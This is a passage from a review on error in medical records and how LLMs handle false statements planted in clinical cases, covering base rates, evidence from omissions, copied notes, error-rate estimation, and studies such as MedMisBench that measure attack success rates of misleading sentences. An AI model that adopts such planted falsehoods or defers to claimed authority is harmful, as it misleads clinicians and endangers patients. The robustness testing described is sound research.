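Even if the record included every true case, the share of true labels would still be 9%. Cutting the false reports from 10% to 1% instead would raise it to 49%. With the original error rates, about 90% of labels would be true for a condition that half the clinic's patients have. A high share of false labels therefore does not in itself show that staff are careless. The invented figures are close to those for penicillin allergy, where the true rate is low, labels are common and most of them are wrong.

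### What "not mentioned" is worth

A missing item is also evidence, though programs have often handled it badly. *Learning From What You Don't Observe* (Peot and Shachter, 2013) begins by distinguishing closed questions, such as "Do you have a rash?", from open ones, such as "What is bothering you today?" If a patient answers the open question with "I have a rash", the doctor can also infer that severe chest pain is less likely, because the patient would probably have mentioned it.

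The size of the effect depends on two numbers. The reportability, P, is the probability that a patient mentions a symptom they have. The reporting bias, B, is how many times more likely people are to report on a symptom when it is present than when it is absent. The likelihood ratio for silence is then B(1 − P)/(B − P). Peot and Shachter's example is a rash with a P of 0.95 and a B of 5, which gives 0.05/0.81, or about 0.06, so silence cuts the odds of a rash by a factor of about 16. As P falls towards zero, the ratio approaches 1, and silence provides less and less evidence about whether the patient has the symptom.

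The severity of the unmentioned symptom matters too. In another of their examples, a skin complaint and a heart attack each start with a probability of 1%. If the patient mentions only a rash, the probability of a heart attack drops to 0.18%. If he mentions only chest pain, the probability of the skin complaint drops less, to 0.4%, because people with chest pain often don't mention a rash.

The man who forgot to mention his apixaban in the emergency department is an example. Suppose that 10% of patients with a head injury take a blood thinner, that 70% of those patients mention it when a nurse asks what medicines they take, and that nobody mentions one they don't take. If a patient doesn't mention a blood thinner, the likelihood ratio is 0.3, and the probability that they take one falls from 10% to 3.2%. A direct question about blood thinners might catch 95% of the people who take one, in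 which case a "no" would lower the probability from 10% to about 0.6%.

A program can get this wrong in either direction. Peot and Shachter complained that diagnostic systems ignored unmentioned findings, which would leave the man at 10%. The opposite mistake is to score everything unreported as absent, which would put him at zero. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) examines this second mistake in the diagnosis of computer network faults. The true cause loses points for every symptom it produced that nobody reported, so the diagnosis fails when few symptoms are reported. Both works propose estimating how findings come to be reported and weighing their absence accordingly.

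Peot and Shachter assume, however, that whatever the patient does say is true. Their reportabilities also come from an expert's judgement, and one value will not fit every item. Some people hide a medicine on purpose, so silence about it is only weak evidence that they don't take it. Peot and Shachter do suggest one adjustment based on the conversation itself, which is to give a patient's silence on some point more weight if he has volunteered a great deal than if he has said little.

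### Three notes, one report

A nurse records the symptom from the earlier example, which has a likelihood ratio of 2.85. A doctor copies it into her own note, and a discharge letter repeats it. A program that treats the three notes as independent findings multiplies the odds by 2.85 three times, a factor of about 23, and calculates a probability of about 85%. The correct probability is still 42%, because the doctor's note and the discharge letter add no new evidence.

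The 85% would be wrong even without copying. If three nurses whose mistakes are independent each asked about the symptom and recorded it, the patient would almost certainly have it. The probability of the disease would then be 49.9%, just under the 50% justified by a symptom known for certain. More reports of the same symptom cannot raise it above 50%. To reach 85%, the doctor would need three different symptoms that are equally strong evidence and related to each other only through the disease.

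*Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence*, by Gammerman and Thatcher, describes most computer diagnosis of its time as "Simple Bayes", which treats symptoms as independent. Gammerman and Thatcher tried to do without this assumption on hospital records of acute abdominal pain. Symptoms such as nausea and vomiting tend to occur together, so assuming independence overcounts the evidence even when the chart is perfectly recorded, and copying makes the overcounting worse.

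The principled solution is to count observations instead of reports. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a scheme that links every report to the original observations it rests on and uses each observation once in the calculation, however many reports inherit it. The nurse's note, the doctor's note and the letter all lead back to one conversation, so together they count as much as the nurse's note alone. The scheme also accounts for sources of unknown reliability. Several separate statements from one such source count for less than the same number from different sources, because if the source is poor, all its statements are less reliable.

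A cruder repair, which needs no links, is to shrink the weight of every observation to allow for overlap. *BayesPath* (2026), a system that reads pathology slides, draws on these "tempered" updates. Giving each of the three notes a third of its weight (the cube root of its ratio) brings the probability back to 42%, which is correct for one symptom recorded three times. But it would also give 42% for three unrelated symptoms that justified 85%, so someone still has to know how much the evidence overlaps.

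Medical records seldom make it easy to trace where a fact came from. Software can find copied text, as it did in the studies of copy-forward, but it finds no match when a doctor reads the nurse's note and types the same fact in her own words. A label that states a source is only as reliable as whoever wrote it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes the weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing in the text authenticates the claim. It also warns that three AI agents that share a model family or an upstream tool may provide much less independent information than one would expect from three messages. An AI scribe, a summariser and a diagnostic assistant in one hospital could easily share a model family or tool in this way.

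Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared facts, because accurate sources agree with each other anyway. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), on conflicting data sources, compares this to a teacher who suspects two pupils of copying because they gave the same wrong answers to a quiz. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), a single shared false value multiplies the odds of copying by about 49, while a shared true value barely changes them. Two sources that agreed on four true values still had a 79% chance of being independent.

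In a chart, two notes that both give "apixiban 25 mg" very probably have a common origin, while a shared "hypertension" is weak evidence of one. But using this clue requires knowing which values are false. Both works therefore jointly estimate which values are true and which sources copied, in repeated rounds. This is feasible for large collections of data but much less so for one patient's chart.

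### Estimating error rates when nobody knows the truth

So far the 10% error rate has been a given. How could anyone measure it without knowing which patients really have the symptom?

Walter and Irwig note that treating one source as the truth, for example by assuming that a senior clinician is always right, biases the estimated error rates of the others. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, mention a case closer to AI, in which computer diagnosis looks worse than it is because researchers take the physician's diagnosis as correct and so count the physician's mistakes against the computer.

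Comparing two imperfect sources can still show how much each one misses. Suppose 1,000 patients attend a heart clinic and 400 of them take a blood thinner, although nobody knows that number. Interviews identify 320 of them, pharmacy records identify 360, and 288 appear in both. For simplicity, neither source ever lists a blood thinner for someone who doesn't take one. The interviews found 288 of the 360 patients in the pharmacy records, so they catch 80% of the patients who take a blood thinner. The pharmacy records include 288 of the 320 patients found by interview, so they catch 90%. Since the 320 patients found by interview are 80% of the total, the total is 400.

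Hui and Walter's method extends this to sources that also make false reports. It applies two tests to everyone in two populations. Each person falls into one of four groups: positive on both tests, on the first only, on the second only, or on neither. The four shares add up to 100%, so each population supplies three independent numbers, and two populations supply six. There are also six unknowns, namely a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each test, and the share of people who are ill in each population. If θ is that share, α the false positive rate and β the false negative rate, the equation for the people who are positive on both tests is

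share positive on both = θ(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − θ)α₁α₂

and the other groups have similar ones. Six equations in six unknowns can be solved.

They tried it on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. The solution estimated that 2.7% of the people in the school district and 71.7% of those at the sanatorium had the disease. The estimated false negative rates were 3.4% for the Mantoux and 3.1% for the Tine. The sanatorium study had also tested 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, and among them the false negative rates were 3.0% and 3.3%. The estimates agree well with these rates, but the comparison checks only the false negatives, since everyone in that group had tuberculosis.

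The method assumes that the disease is more common in one population than in the other, that each test has the same error rates in both, and that the two tests' errors are independent, so that among people who are ill, a miss by one test doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. Hui and Walter thought independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example used two skin tests on the arm, for which independence is less plausible.

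Every solution also has a counterpart that fits the data equally well, in which the ill and the well are swapped and the results of both tests mean the opposite. To rule it out, the analyst needs outside knowledge that at least one test is better than chance.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had medical records in mind from the start. Their model covers several observers who each record an answer about the same patients, with any number of possible answers. The documentation of the statistical language Stan describes the original use as coding what doctors say about patient histories. The calculation goes round in a loop:

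1. Make a first guess at each patient's true answer, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare every observer with those guesses and estimate how often each one mistakes one answer for another.
3. Work out each patient's answer again, this time giving more weight to the observers who seem reliable.
4. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". It often estimates error rates of exactly zero or 100%, which no real observer has.

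Copied records violate the independence that both methods assume. Suppose the heart clinic's medication list is filled in by a clerk from the interview instead of coming from the pharmacy. Then 320 patients appear in both sources and none appear in only one. In a fracture clinic with the same practice, where 100 of 1,000 patients take a blood thinner, 80 appear in both. Hui and Walter's equations then have a solution in which both sources are perfect and 32% of the heart patients and 8% of the fracture patients take a blood thinner. The true figures are 40% and 10%, and each source misses one in five of the patients who take the drug.

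Partial copying causes subtler errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to detect or miss the same patients. They generated 1,000 data sets for each of 504 combinations of settings and analysed them as if the tests were independent. This analysis overestimated the share of ill people that each linked test detects, by a median of 9.4 percentage points. The 95% intervals for these shares contained the true value about 18% of the time, and only about 5% of the time in the largest samples, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong values.

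Okkaoglu and colleagues then applied the usual statistical checks for hidden links between tests. The most sensitive check detected a problem in 74.3% of the data sets, but it identified the linked pair only 12.1% of the time and flagged the two unlinked tests instead 64.9% of the time. This happens because the linked tests agree with each other most, so the model treats them as the accurate ones and then can't explain the results of the other two. The checks worked properly when the unlinked tests were much more accurate than the linked pair. Similarly, two notes with a common origin would look like the best sources in a patient's chart.

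### Believing too much and believing too little

When the error rate is known, a reasoner does best by discounting every report by the right amount. Of the 1,000 clinic patients, 356 have the symptom on record. Of those 356, 288 really have the symptom and 148 have the disease, so the right estimate of their chance of disease is 42%. A reasoner that believes every report puts it at 50% and passes 68 false symptoms on to whoever reads its notes next. One that ignores what patients say puts it at 20%, less than half the true rate, and discards 288 true reports to avoid 68 false ones.

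Even the reasoner with the right figure gives the same 42% to patients whose report is true and to those whose report is false. Discounting the reports makes the probability correct for the group as a whole, but it doesn't identify which patients are the 68.

It is hard to adjust one's trust in a source correctly as its reports come in. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to measure how misjudging the quality of evidence affects accuracy. One can judge a source's quality by comparing its past reports with what turned out to be true. If the truth never becomes known, one can instead trust the source more when it agrees with what one already believes and less when it doesn't. In their simulations, an agent that adjusted its trust in this second way over ten reports ended up about as accurate as one that kept its initial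 trust fixed.

In clinical tools, the second method makes a patient with an unusual but true history look unreliable, so the people whose reports matter most get the least credit. It also accepts errors that sound plausible. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a model adopts an outside error more often when the error matches an answer the model already found plausible.

A similar tension occurs when new information about a patient arrives. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, gave models an earlier judgement about intensive care patients and asked for a new estimate. When the earlier judgement changed the estimate, it increased the error more often than it reduced it. Their method for validating revisions produced fewer but more reliable ones, though a tool that revises its estimates only on strong grounds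 will sometimes keep an old error.

### When to check again

Discounting is what a reasoner does when it can't check. Often the clinician can, at a price. A simple rule is to check when

(chance that the check uncovers an error that would change the decision) × (harm avoided) > (cost of the check).

After the nurse's open question, there is a 3.2% chance that the man with the head injury takes a blood thinner. Suppose that a call to his pharmacy costs $10 in staff time, and that sending a patient on a blood thinner home without a scan does $2,000 worth of harm on average, counting both the few who bleed and the many who don't. The call is then worth 0.032 × $2,000 = $64, so somebody should make it. It breaks even when the chance is 0.5%, which is roughly what the chance would be if he answered "no" to the direct question. Asking the direct question first is therefore the cheapest option.

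This calculation assumes that the pharmacy knows about every such prescription. If it knew about only half, the call would be worth $32. A check that repeats the original source is worth almost nothing by this rule, however cheap it is, because rereading the emergency note or asking the man the same open question ten minutes later will usually yield the names of the same two drugs.

The rule also sets different priorities than an error rate alone would. An entry that is probably wrong can wait if it has no bearing on today's decision, while one that is almost certainly right may deserve a phone call if a mistake in it could kill the patient. Peot and Shachter mention that some diagnostic programs already chose their next question by the value of the information it would bring. Those programs were choosing among findings they didn't yet have, but the same arithmetic would work for a finding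 already in the chart.

### What a chart can reveal about itself

Checking a record for internal consistency takes very little effort. It works when a false entry is improbable, either in itself or given the rest of the chart. A weight of 700 kg is implausible in any chart. An age of 85 conflicts with a date of birth in 1968, and "no known allergies" in one note conflicts with "anaphylaxis to penicillin" in another.

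When entries in a patient's record contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction does not show which. A majority vote is a poor way to decide, because two of three matching notes may have been copied from the third, and the note that disagrees may be the only one written by someone who asked the patient.

No internal check can detect a falsehood that is plausible and fits the rest of the record. Two men might have identical charts, each listing a blood pressure tablet and a statin, when one of them also takes apixaban, a blood thinner, and forgot to say so. A program that reads only the chart receives the same input for both men, so even better software would have no basis for treating them differently. It can estimate that 3.2% of such men take a blood thinner, and it can recommend asking a question or making a phone call.

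Suppose the record had mentioned the man's blood clot from three months before, and that 90% of patients with such a recent clot take a blood thinner. His silence, with the same ratio of 0.3, would then leave a 73% chance that he takes one, and the two-drug list would look suspicious.

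## Experiments that put a false statement into a written case or record

A clinician reading a chart can seldom tell which of its sentences is false. Researchers can get around this by adding one false statement to a case whose right answer they know and counting how often a model accepts it. The counts are exact, but they depend on which statement the researchers chose, and false statements that are easy to write and score are often unlike the mistakes that patients and clinicians make.

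### Invented diseases, tests and signs

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 patient cases, which physicians checked. Each case included one made-up laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition, and came in a short and a long version with the same medical content. Six models worked through the cases under three conditions, giving 5,400 answers. The first condition used the models' default settings, the second added a warning to the prompt that the information might be inaccurate, and the third set the temperature (how much chance goes into a model's choice of words) to zero.

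Medical Economics reported in *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) that an answer failed if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid medical information. An answer passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or didn't mention it.

On average the models failed 66% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the lowest failure rate on default settings, 53%, and a distilled (smaller, derived) version of the Chinese model DeepSeek had the highest, more than 80%. The one-line warning brought the average down to 44% and GPT-4o's rate to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes chance from the replies, made no significant difference. That would be expected if the most probable reply already treats the invented disease as real, because the model then gives that reply every time. The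 short versions of the cases had slightly higher odds of failure than the long ones.

Omar and colleagues call every failure a hallucination, but the invented disease is an input error, and the hallucination is the paragraph a model then writes about its causes and treatment. Their single failure rate also counts a model that repeats a made-up sign in passing the same as one that recommends treatment for a made-up disease, though the second failure is far more serious. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) object to this kind of counting in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. In their orthodontic test, 45 of the 100 questions name something that doesn't exist, and they sort the answers by what a clinician acting on them would do. Omar and colleagues' pass mark is also generous, because a model that silently leaves out the strange term passes even though the clinician who mistyped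 it never learns of the mistake.

The review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classes putting a nonexistent disease into a chart as intentional misrepresentation that does not mimic real-world conditions. Omar said in Mount Sinai's 2025 press release on the study, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, that false details easily mislead chatbots, whether they are intentional or accidental. A scribe can accidentally produce a nonexistent term by garbling a drug's name, but most input errors name real things, such as a drug the patient stopped taking last year. A model could in principle detect that a disease appears nowhere in the medical literature, but it has no such clue when a chart wrongly lists warfarin.

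### False advice in real discharge notes

The same group published a larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. It covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, as Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements*. The press release from the group's own institution, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives nine models and over a million prompts. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes where the false claims came from:

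- Real discharge notes from MIMIC, a research database of hospital records. Two physicians put one false recommendation into each note.
- Health myths from Reddit and similar discussions. Physicians picked 140 from more than 760 posts.
- Simulated cases that physicians had validated.

The model received each claim in a neutral prompt with an instruction to identify anything medically incorrect or fabricated. Ten other versions supported the claim with a logical fallacy, such as the statement that many people agree with it or that a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience endorses it.

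Under the neutral prompt, the models accepted 46.1% of the false recommendations in discharge notes and 8.9% of the Reddit myths. Across all three collections they accepted 32%, according to Science-Based Medicine. Most of the fallacies lowered acceptance, and saying that a claim was popular cut it to about one in eight. Only two framings raised it, both slightly. It rose to 35% with the senior clinician's endorsement and to 34% with a "slippery slope" warning that ignoring the advice could have serious consequences.

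The models accepted false claims in plain clinical prose more readily than claims backed by most kinds of bad argument, plausibly because bad arguments often contain recognizable wording. Phrases such as "everyone knows" accompany a lot of poor health advice online, and a model can learn that association without knowing anything about the claim itself. The false line in a discharge note has no such marker, since it appears in a list of sound recommendations and has the same form as they do. In the text that models learn from, sentences of that form are usually true. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, told Mount Sinai that how a claim is written matters more to these models than whether it is correct. Something similar may happen to people. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* argues that readers take medical language itself as a sign of credibility.

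The comparison between the notes and Reddit is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems, because the two collections contained different falsehoods. The notes told patients with a bleeding, inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and told others to avoid citrus before laboratory tests, while the Reddit myths included rectal garlic. The milk recommendation sounds like ordinary medical advice, whereas the training data probably included many articles debunking the more colourful myths. Acceptance rates were also low for the simulated cases, which physicians had designed to be realistic, so a professional tone can't be the whole explanation. The effect of the fallacies is better established, because the researchers kept the claim the same and changed only how it was framed.

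The models missed 46.1% of the false content in the notes, even though they were prompted to look for it. Summarisers don't usually have that instruction.

Among the 20 models, GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements and the small model Gemma-3-4B more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, accepted over 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. Training on medical text did not reliably help. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none of the false statements, but only because it refused to answer almost every question.

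### One false sentence against a correct answer

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a falsehood changes a model's answer to a clinical question, while Omar's group measured whether the model accepts it. The researchers kept 10,932 multiple-choice questions out of 25,726 from five existing medical question sets, which range from licensing exams to Chinese questions about the course of a patient's care. Another LLM then wrote a sentence supporting each wrong option, for a total of 48,889 misleading sentences.

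In the main test, a model answers the original question, then answers it again with one false sentence added in favour of a wrong option. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong when the false sentence is added.

Zhou and colleagues tested seven models, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 11 configurations. Adding a false sentence lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. The attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, was 51.5%. Per 100 questions, the models first answered about 71 correctly and then got about 37 of those wrong, while three or four initially wrong answers became right. When a model abandoned a correct answer, it usually switched to the option that the false sentence supported, and these switches accounted for 45.4 of the 51.5 percentage points.

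Models that were accurate on the original questions could still lose much of that accuracy when a false statement was added. Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort had the best original accuracy, 83.5%, but fell to 29.9%. GPT-5.4 at medium effort started slightly lower, at 81.3%, and fell to 53.0%. All seven models date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better or worse.

The false sentences were of five types. Those that invented an exception or contraindication to the correct treatment had the highest attack success rate, 64.1%. Sentences that moved a numerical cut-off succeeded 60.9% of the time. One stated that a heart attack patient should get metoprolol whenever the systolic blood pressure stays above 90. Sentences that reversed a relationship or a sequence of events succeeded 53.4% of the time, and those that reinterpreted one of the patient's features 50.4%. Sentences that drew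 attention to an irrelevant detail of the case, such as a recent scan with contrast dye, had the lowest rate, 20.9%. This type also looks most like a stray false entry in a patient's history.

A second test gave the model a sentence for every option at once, including a true one for the correct answer. Average accuracy was then 70.5%, almost the same as without any added sentences, and the attack success rate fell to 18.7%. That rate stayed below 10% for the GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro configurations but reached 52.0% for MedGemma, a model trained for medicine. This suggests that a false entry in a chart does the most damage when nothing else in the chart contradicts it, as was the case with the forgotten apixaban.

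To check whether the results depended on the LLM that wrote the sentences, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new ones for 600 of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate was 63.8% with the original sentences and 63.0% with the new ones.

### Who the claim comes from

Each false sentence in MedMisBench also had one of three kinds of provenance, or attributed source. It was stated as fact with no source, attributed to the patient or a relative, or attributed to an authority such as a guideline, a discharge note or a hospital protocol. The table shows attack success rates when a model saw one false sentence.

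| Model and reasoning effort | Patient | No source | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium | 6.0% | 55.1% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 12.1% | 58.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 13.9% | 84.6% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, medium | 14.0% | 67.7% | 78.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.2% | 73.1% | 80.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 38.0% | 75.4% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.3% | 74.1% | 77.3% |
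| Mean of all 11 configurations | 18.5% | 65.2% | 69.5% |

Attributing a false claim to an authority rather than to nobody made little difference on average, and it made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly less likely to accept the claim. Models were much less likely to accept claims attributed to the patient. To check that this didn't depend on which questions got which label, Zhou and colleagues rotated the three kinds of provenance among the same 600 questions, and the pattern remained. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, accepted 15.7% of the patients' claims and 87.8% of the authorities'. A study of models' reasoning traces, discussed with the tests of detection methods, found the same effect.

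None of these experiments tracked a claim from the patient to a note and then to a model, so what follows is an inference. Clinicians routinely leave out that a claim came from the patient when they write notes. "Patient believes the rash was caused by penicillin" becomes "penicillin allergy", and "says he takes no blood thinners" becomes "no anticoagulants". If models treat the two versions as they did in MedMisBench, they would be more likely to accept an error after this rewriting, although nobody has added any evidence. Copy-forward would then carry the unattributed version into later notes.

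Most of the patients' claims in MedMisBench are opinions on medical questions. In one of them, a father says that the mother's recent whooping cough vaccine exempts the family from preventive antibiotics. A doctor would discount that claim, and a model should too. Patients are a far better source on what they took that morning or when their pain began. The 18.5% therefore doesn't show how much weight models give to patients' reports of their own medicines, and a model that discounted those reports as heavily would reject accurate information.

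*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (October 2026) tested the effect of authority more cleanly by keeping the wrong claim constant. It gave five models a wrong diagnosis alongside radiology cases, sometimes adding that a specialist had endorsed it. With the endorsement, the odds that a model would adopt the wrong diagnosis were 2.92 times as high, and average accuracy fell to 35.5%. The models' stated confidence was about the same for right and wrong answers, so a clinician could not have used it to tell them apart. Authority did matter here, unlike in MedMisBench's comparison of unattributed and authoritative sentences. One possible reason is that a sentence stated as medical fact already sounds authoritative, while a suggested diagnosis sounds like a guess unless a specialist endorses it.

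### How harmful the wrong answers were

A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers from seven countries reviewed 89 of the answers that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave after reading a false sentence. The panel put 34 of them (38.2%) in the worst category, for wrong answers that relied on the false sentence and could cause serious harm if acted on. Another 41 were wrong, with low or moderate potential for harm. Only five were correct and rejected the false sentence.

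The 38.2% describes how serious the failures were, not the share of all answers that were dangerous. The reviewed sample evidently consisted mostly of failures: at least 75 of its 89 answers were wrong. Over the whole benchmark, the same three models got between 47% and 70% of the questions wrong when a false sentence was added.

The rate also depends on how the reviewers' ratings are combined. Two reviewers rated 64 of the answers and gave the same harm score 62.5% of the time. Zhou and colleagues used the more severe rating for the headline figure. When they counted an answer as worst-case only if both reviewers had rated it that way, the rate was 20.2%.

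In a statistical analysis that adjusted for the type of falsehood and the AI model tested, the odds of a worst-case answer were also about a twentieth as high when the false sentence was attributed to a patient as when it was unattributed. The odds were more than twice as high for an invented exception as for a reinterpreted feature of the case.

### Longer reasoning, warnings and web search

More reasoning lowered the attack success rate for some models and raised it for others. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 39.6% with no reasoning to 36.1% at medium effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 42.6% at low effort to 39.9% at medium. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 61.7% at low effort to 65.0% at high. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rose from 37.5% at minimal effort to 54.0% at medium, even though its accuracy on the original questions improved from 71.0% to 77.6%. Longer reasoning gives a model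 more opportunity to detect that a sentence is false, but also more opportunity to reason correctly from a false premise.

Zhou and colleagues then used the set of 600 questions to test warning the models that the added context might be false, outdated, irrelevant or misleading, and that they should ignore it if it conflicted with the case or with accepted medical knowledge. The attack success rate fell from 62.3% to 48.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 39.0% to 28.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.5% to 57.4% for Qwen3.6-27B. Omar and colleagues got a larger effect from their one-line warning. On the original questions, Gemini's accuracy dropped from 85.3% to 81.5% with the warning, while Claude's hardly changed and Qwen's rose slightly.

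Web search produced the largest improvement, but the researchers tested it only on the 93 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 27 of them correctly, then got 22 of those wrong after a false sentence was added, an attack success rate of 81.5%. With search, it answered 31 correctly and then got five of those wrong, a rate of 16.1%. Flash-Lite's rate fell less, from 78.3% to 40.7%.

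Web search and the warning both suit the kind of falsehood in the benchmark. A search can establish a medical fact, such as whether metoprolol is right for a heart attack at a given blood pressure, but not whether the man in the emergency department takes apixaban, because no website records that. The warning instructs the model to rely on "the original clinical facts" when something conflicts with them. If those facts are wrong, a model that follows the warning will keep relying on the mistake even when other information contradicts it.

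### When a changed answer is the right one

MedMisBench counts every abandoned answer as a failure, which is fair only if the original answer is still right after the new sentence is added. The panel checked this on the same 89 questions and judged that the original answer was still right in 84.3% of them and that the added sentence was clearly false in 73.0%. In three cases the sentence was potentially true. The check left out the Chinese questions, a fifth of the benchmark, because some reviewers couldn't read Chinese.

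Some of the 51.5% must therefore be reasonable changes of answer. If the new sentence really did change the right answer in 15.7% of the questions, and the models switched on every one of those, they failed on 35.8 of the remaining 84.3 questions in every hundred, or about 42%. This is a rough correction from a small sample, but the effect is large even on that unfavourable assumption. Ambiguous questions don't explain the harm ratings either, because the worst-case rate rose from 38.2% to 44.6% when Zhou and colleagues kept only the clear falsehoods.

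A larger problem is that the benchmark leaves out the false patient facts that matter most, such as a wrong allergy or a missing blood thinner. Under its rules, an added sentence doesn't qualify as an irrelevant detail if it would really change the patient's care. Suppose an exam question asks how to treat a streptococcal throat infection, and the right answer is penicillin. If someone adds a false statement that the patient's throat swelled shut after penicillin last year, a good doctor would switch to another antibiotic, and so should a model, because that is the right response to the information available.

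A low attack success rate is an ambiguous measure of safety with patient facts, because a model that ignored every new sentence would score zero. That model would also ignore correct new information, such as what a patient's wife reports when she brings in the pill box. To test this properly, researchers would have to add both true and false patient facts, each of which should change the answer if true, and credit the model for asking a question or making its advice conditional. The multiple-choice format allows neither response. The *Lancet Digital Health* study had a similar restriction, since the models could only accept or reject each claim.

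Omar's two studies and MedMisBench mainly plant false medical facts. MedMisBench comes closest to a wrong number when it moves a cut-off, which changes the normal range but not the patient's result. A textbook is enough to catch that error. An error in the patient's result is harder to detect, for example when somebody copies a potassium level of 5.3 as 3.5. Both values are believable, but 5.3 is high and 3.5 is at the bottom of the normal range, and only the laboratory's own report would reveal the mistake. Other experiments test spelling errors, which leave the patient's facts intact.

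### Unconfirmed diagnoses in hospital notes

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested errors more like those in real charts by altering the patient's own record. They used 300 hospital admissions from an older version of MIMIC, whose notes predate LLMs. The models had to read all the notes from an admission and write the part of the discharge summary describing what happened in hospital.

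For each admission, Liu and colleagues had an LLM rephrase one passage of a note without changing its meaning, then add a diagnosis that the patient's notes and billing codes did not mention. The added text presented the diagnosis as a possibility that nobody had confirmed or ruled out. The summarising model read the record with the rephrased passage, both with and without the added diagnosis. Liu and colleagues counted a diagnosis as propagated if it appeared only in the summary of the record that included it. Because both versions contained AI-rewritten text, the comparison isolates the effect of the added diagnosis.

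Some diagnoses were "related", meaning they often accompany the patient's main illness, and others were "unrelated", meaning they rarely do. The main model, Gemma-4-26B, repeated 24.6% of the related diagnoses and 16.1% of the unrelated ones in its summaries, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones.

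Nearly all of the propagated diagnoses were still described as uncertain, and at most 0.6% of the summaries stated the condition as confirmed. It is reassuring that a single AI summary rarely turned a "possible" diagnosis into a definite one. But the experiment covers only one round of summarising, and a real chart goes through many. Liu and colleagues leave repeated rounds to future work.

The models were instructed to write only from the notes and to hedge whatever the notes hedged, so a model that included "possible pulmonary embolism" because a note mentioned it was following its instructions. A checker that compared the summary with the chart would approve it. The models that left the diagnosis out weren't necessarily better at detecting the error. Gemma-4-31B and Gemma-4-26B propagated it the most but also wrote the most accurate summaries of the unaltered records, while the model that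 propagated it the least wrote the least accurate ones, possibly because a better summariser omits less of what is in the notes, including the mistakes.

The wording of the planted diagnosis also mattered. When a different LLM, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, wrote the additions, the main model propagated only 10.2% of the related diagnoses and 8.3% of the unrelated ones. Length may explain the difference. Nemotron's additions were typically five or six words long, compared with 16 for the other LLM's, and additions of 7 to 12 words propagated at about the same rate whichever LLM had written them (13.5% and 14.3%). Liu and colleagues call this explanation suggestive because the groups were small.

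General measures of quality did not reveal the planted errors. Liu and colleagues compared summaries of the altered and unaltered records on similarity to the clinician's own summary and on ratings by another LLM. Only 2 of 70 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and both differences were small. A quarter of the planted diagnoses appeared in the summaries, but a hospital that monitored its summariser with such scores would see nothing unusual.

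A clinician on the research team then reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered record, and agreed with the automatic scoring on 22 of them. Only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses were actually unsupported by the record. The researchers had used billing codes to check whether a patient had a condition, and notes can describe the same condition in other words. Of those 14 diagnoses, seven had propagated, and the clinician thought that five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Because the researchers had chosen the pairs so that half showed propagation, seven of 14 is not an estimate of the rate in practice. The judgements also come from a single clinician.

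### What AI-written notes do without any planted error

Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment on the same admissions, without planting a diagnosis. They had an LLM summarize the earlier notes and added its text to the record until the summaries made up between 5% and 50% of it. For comparison, they inserted the same amount of text copied from earlier human-written notes, or standard boilerplate with no patient information. This kind of repetition is already common in real charts and is known as note bloat.

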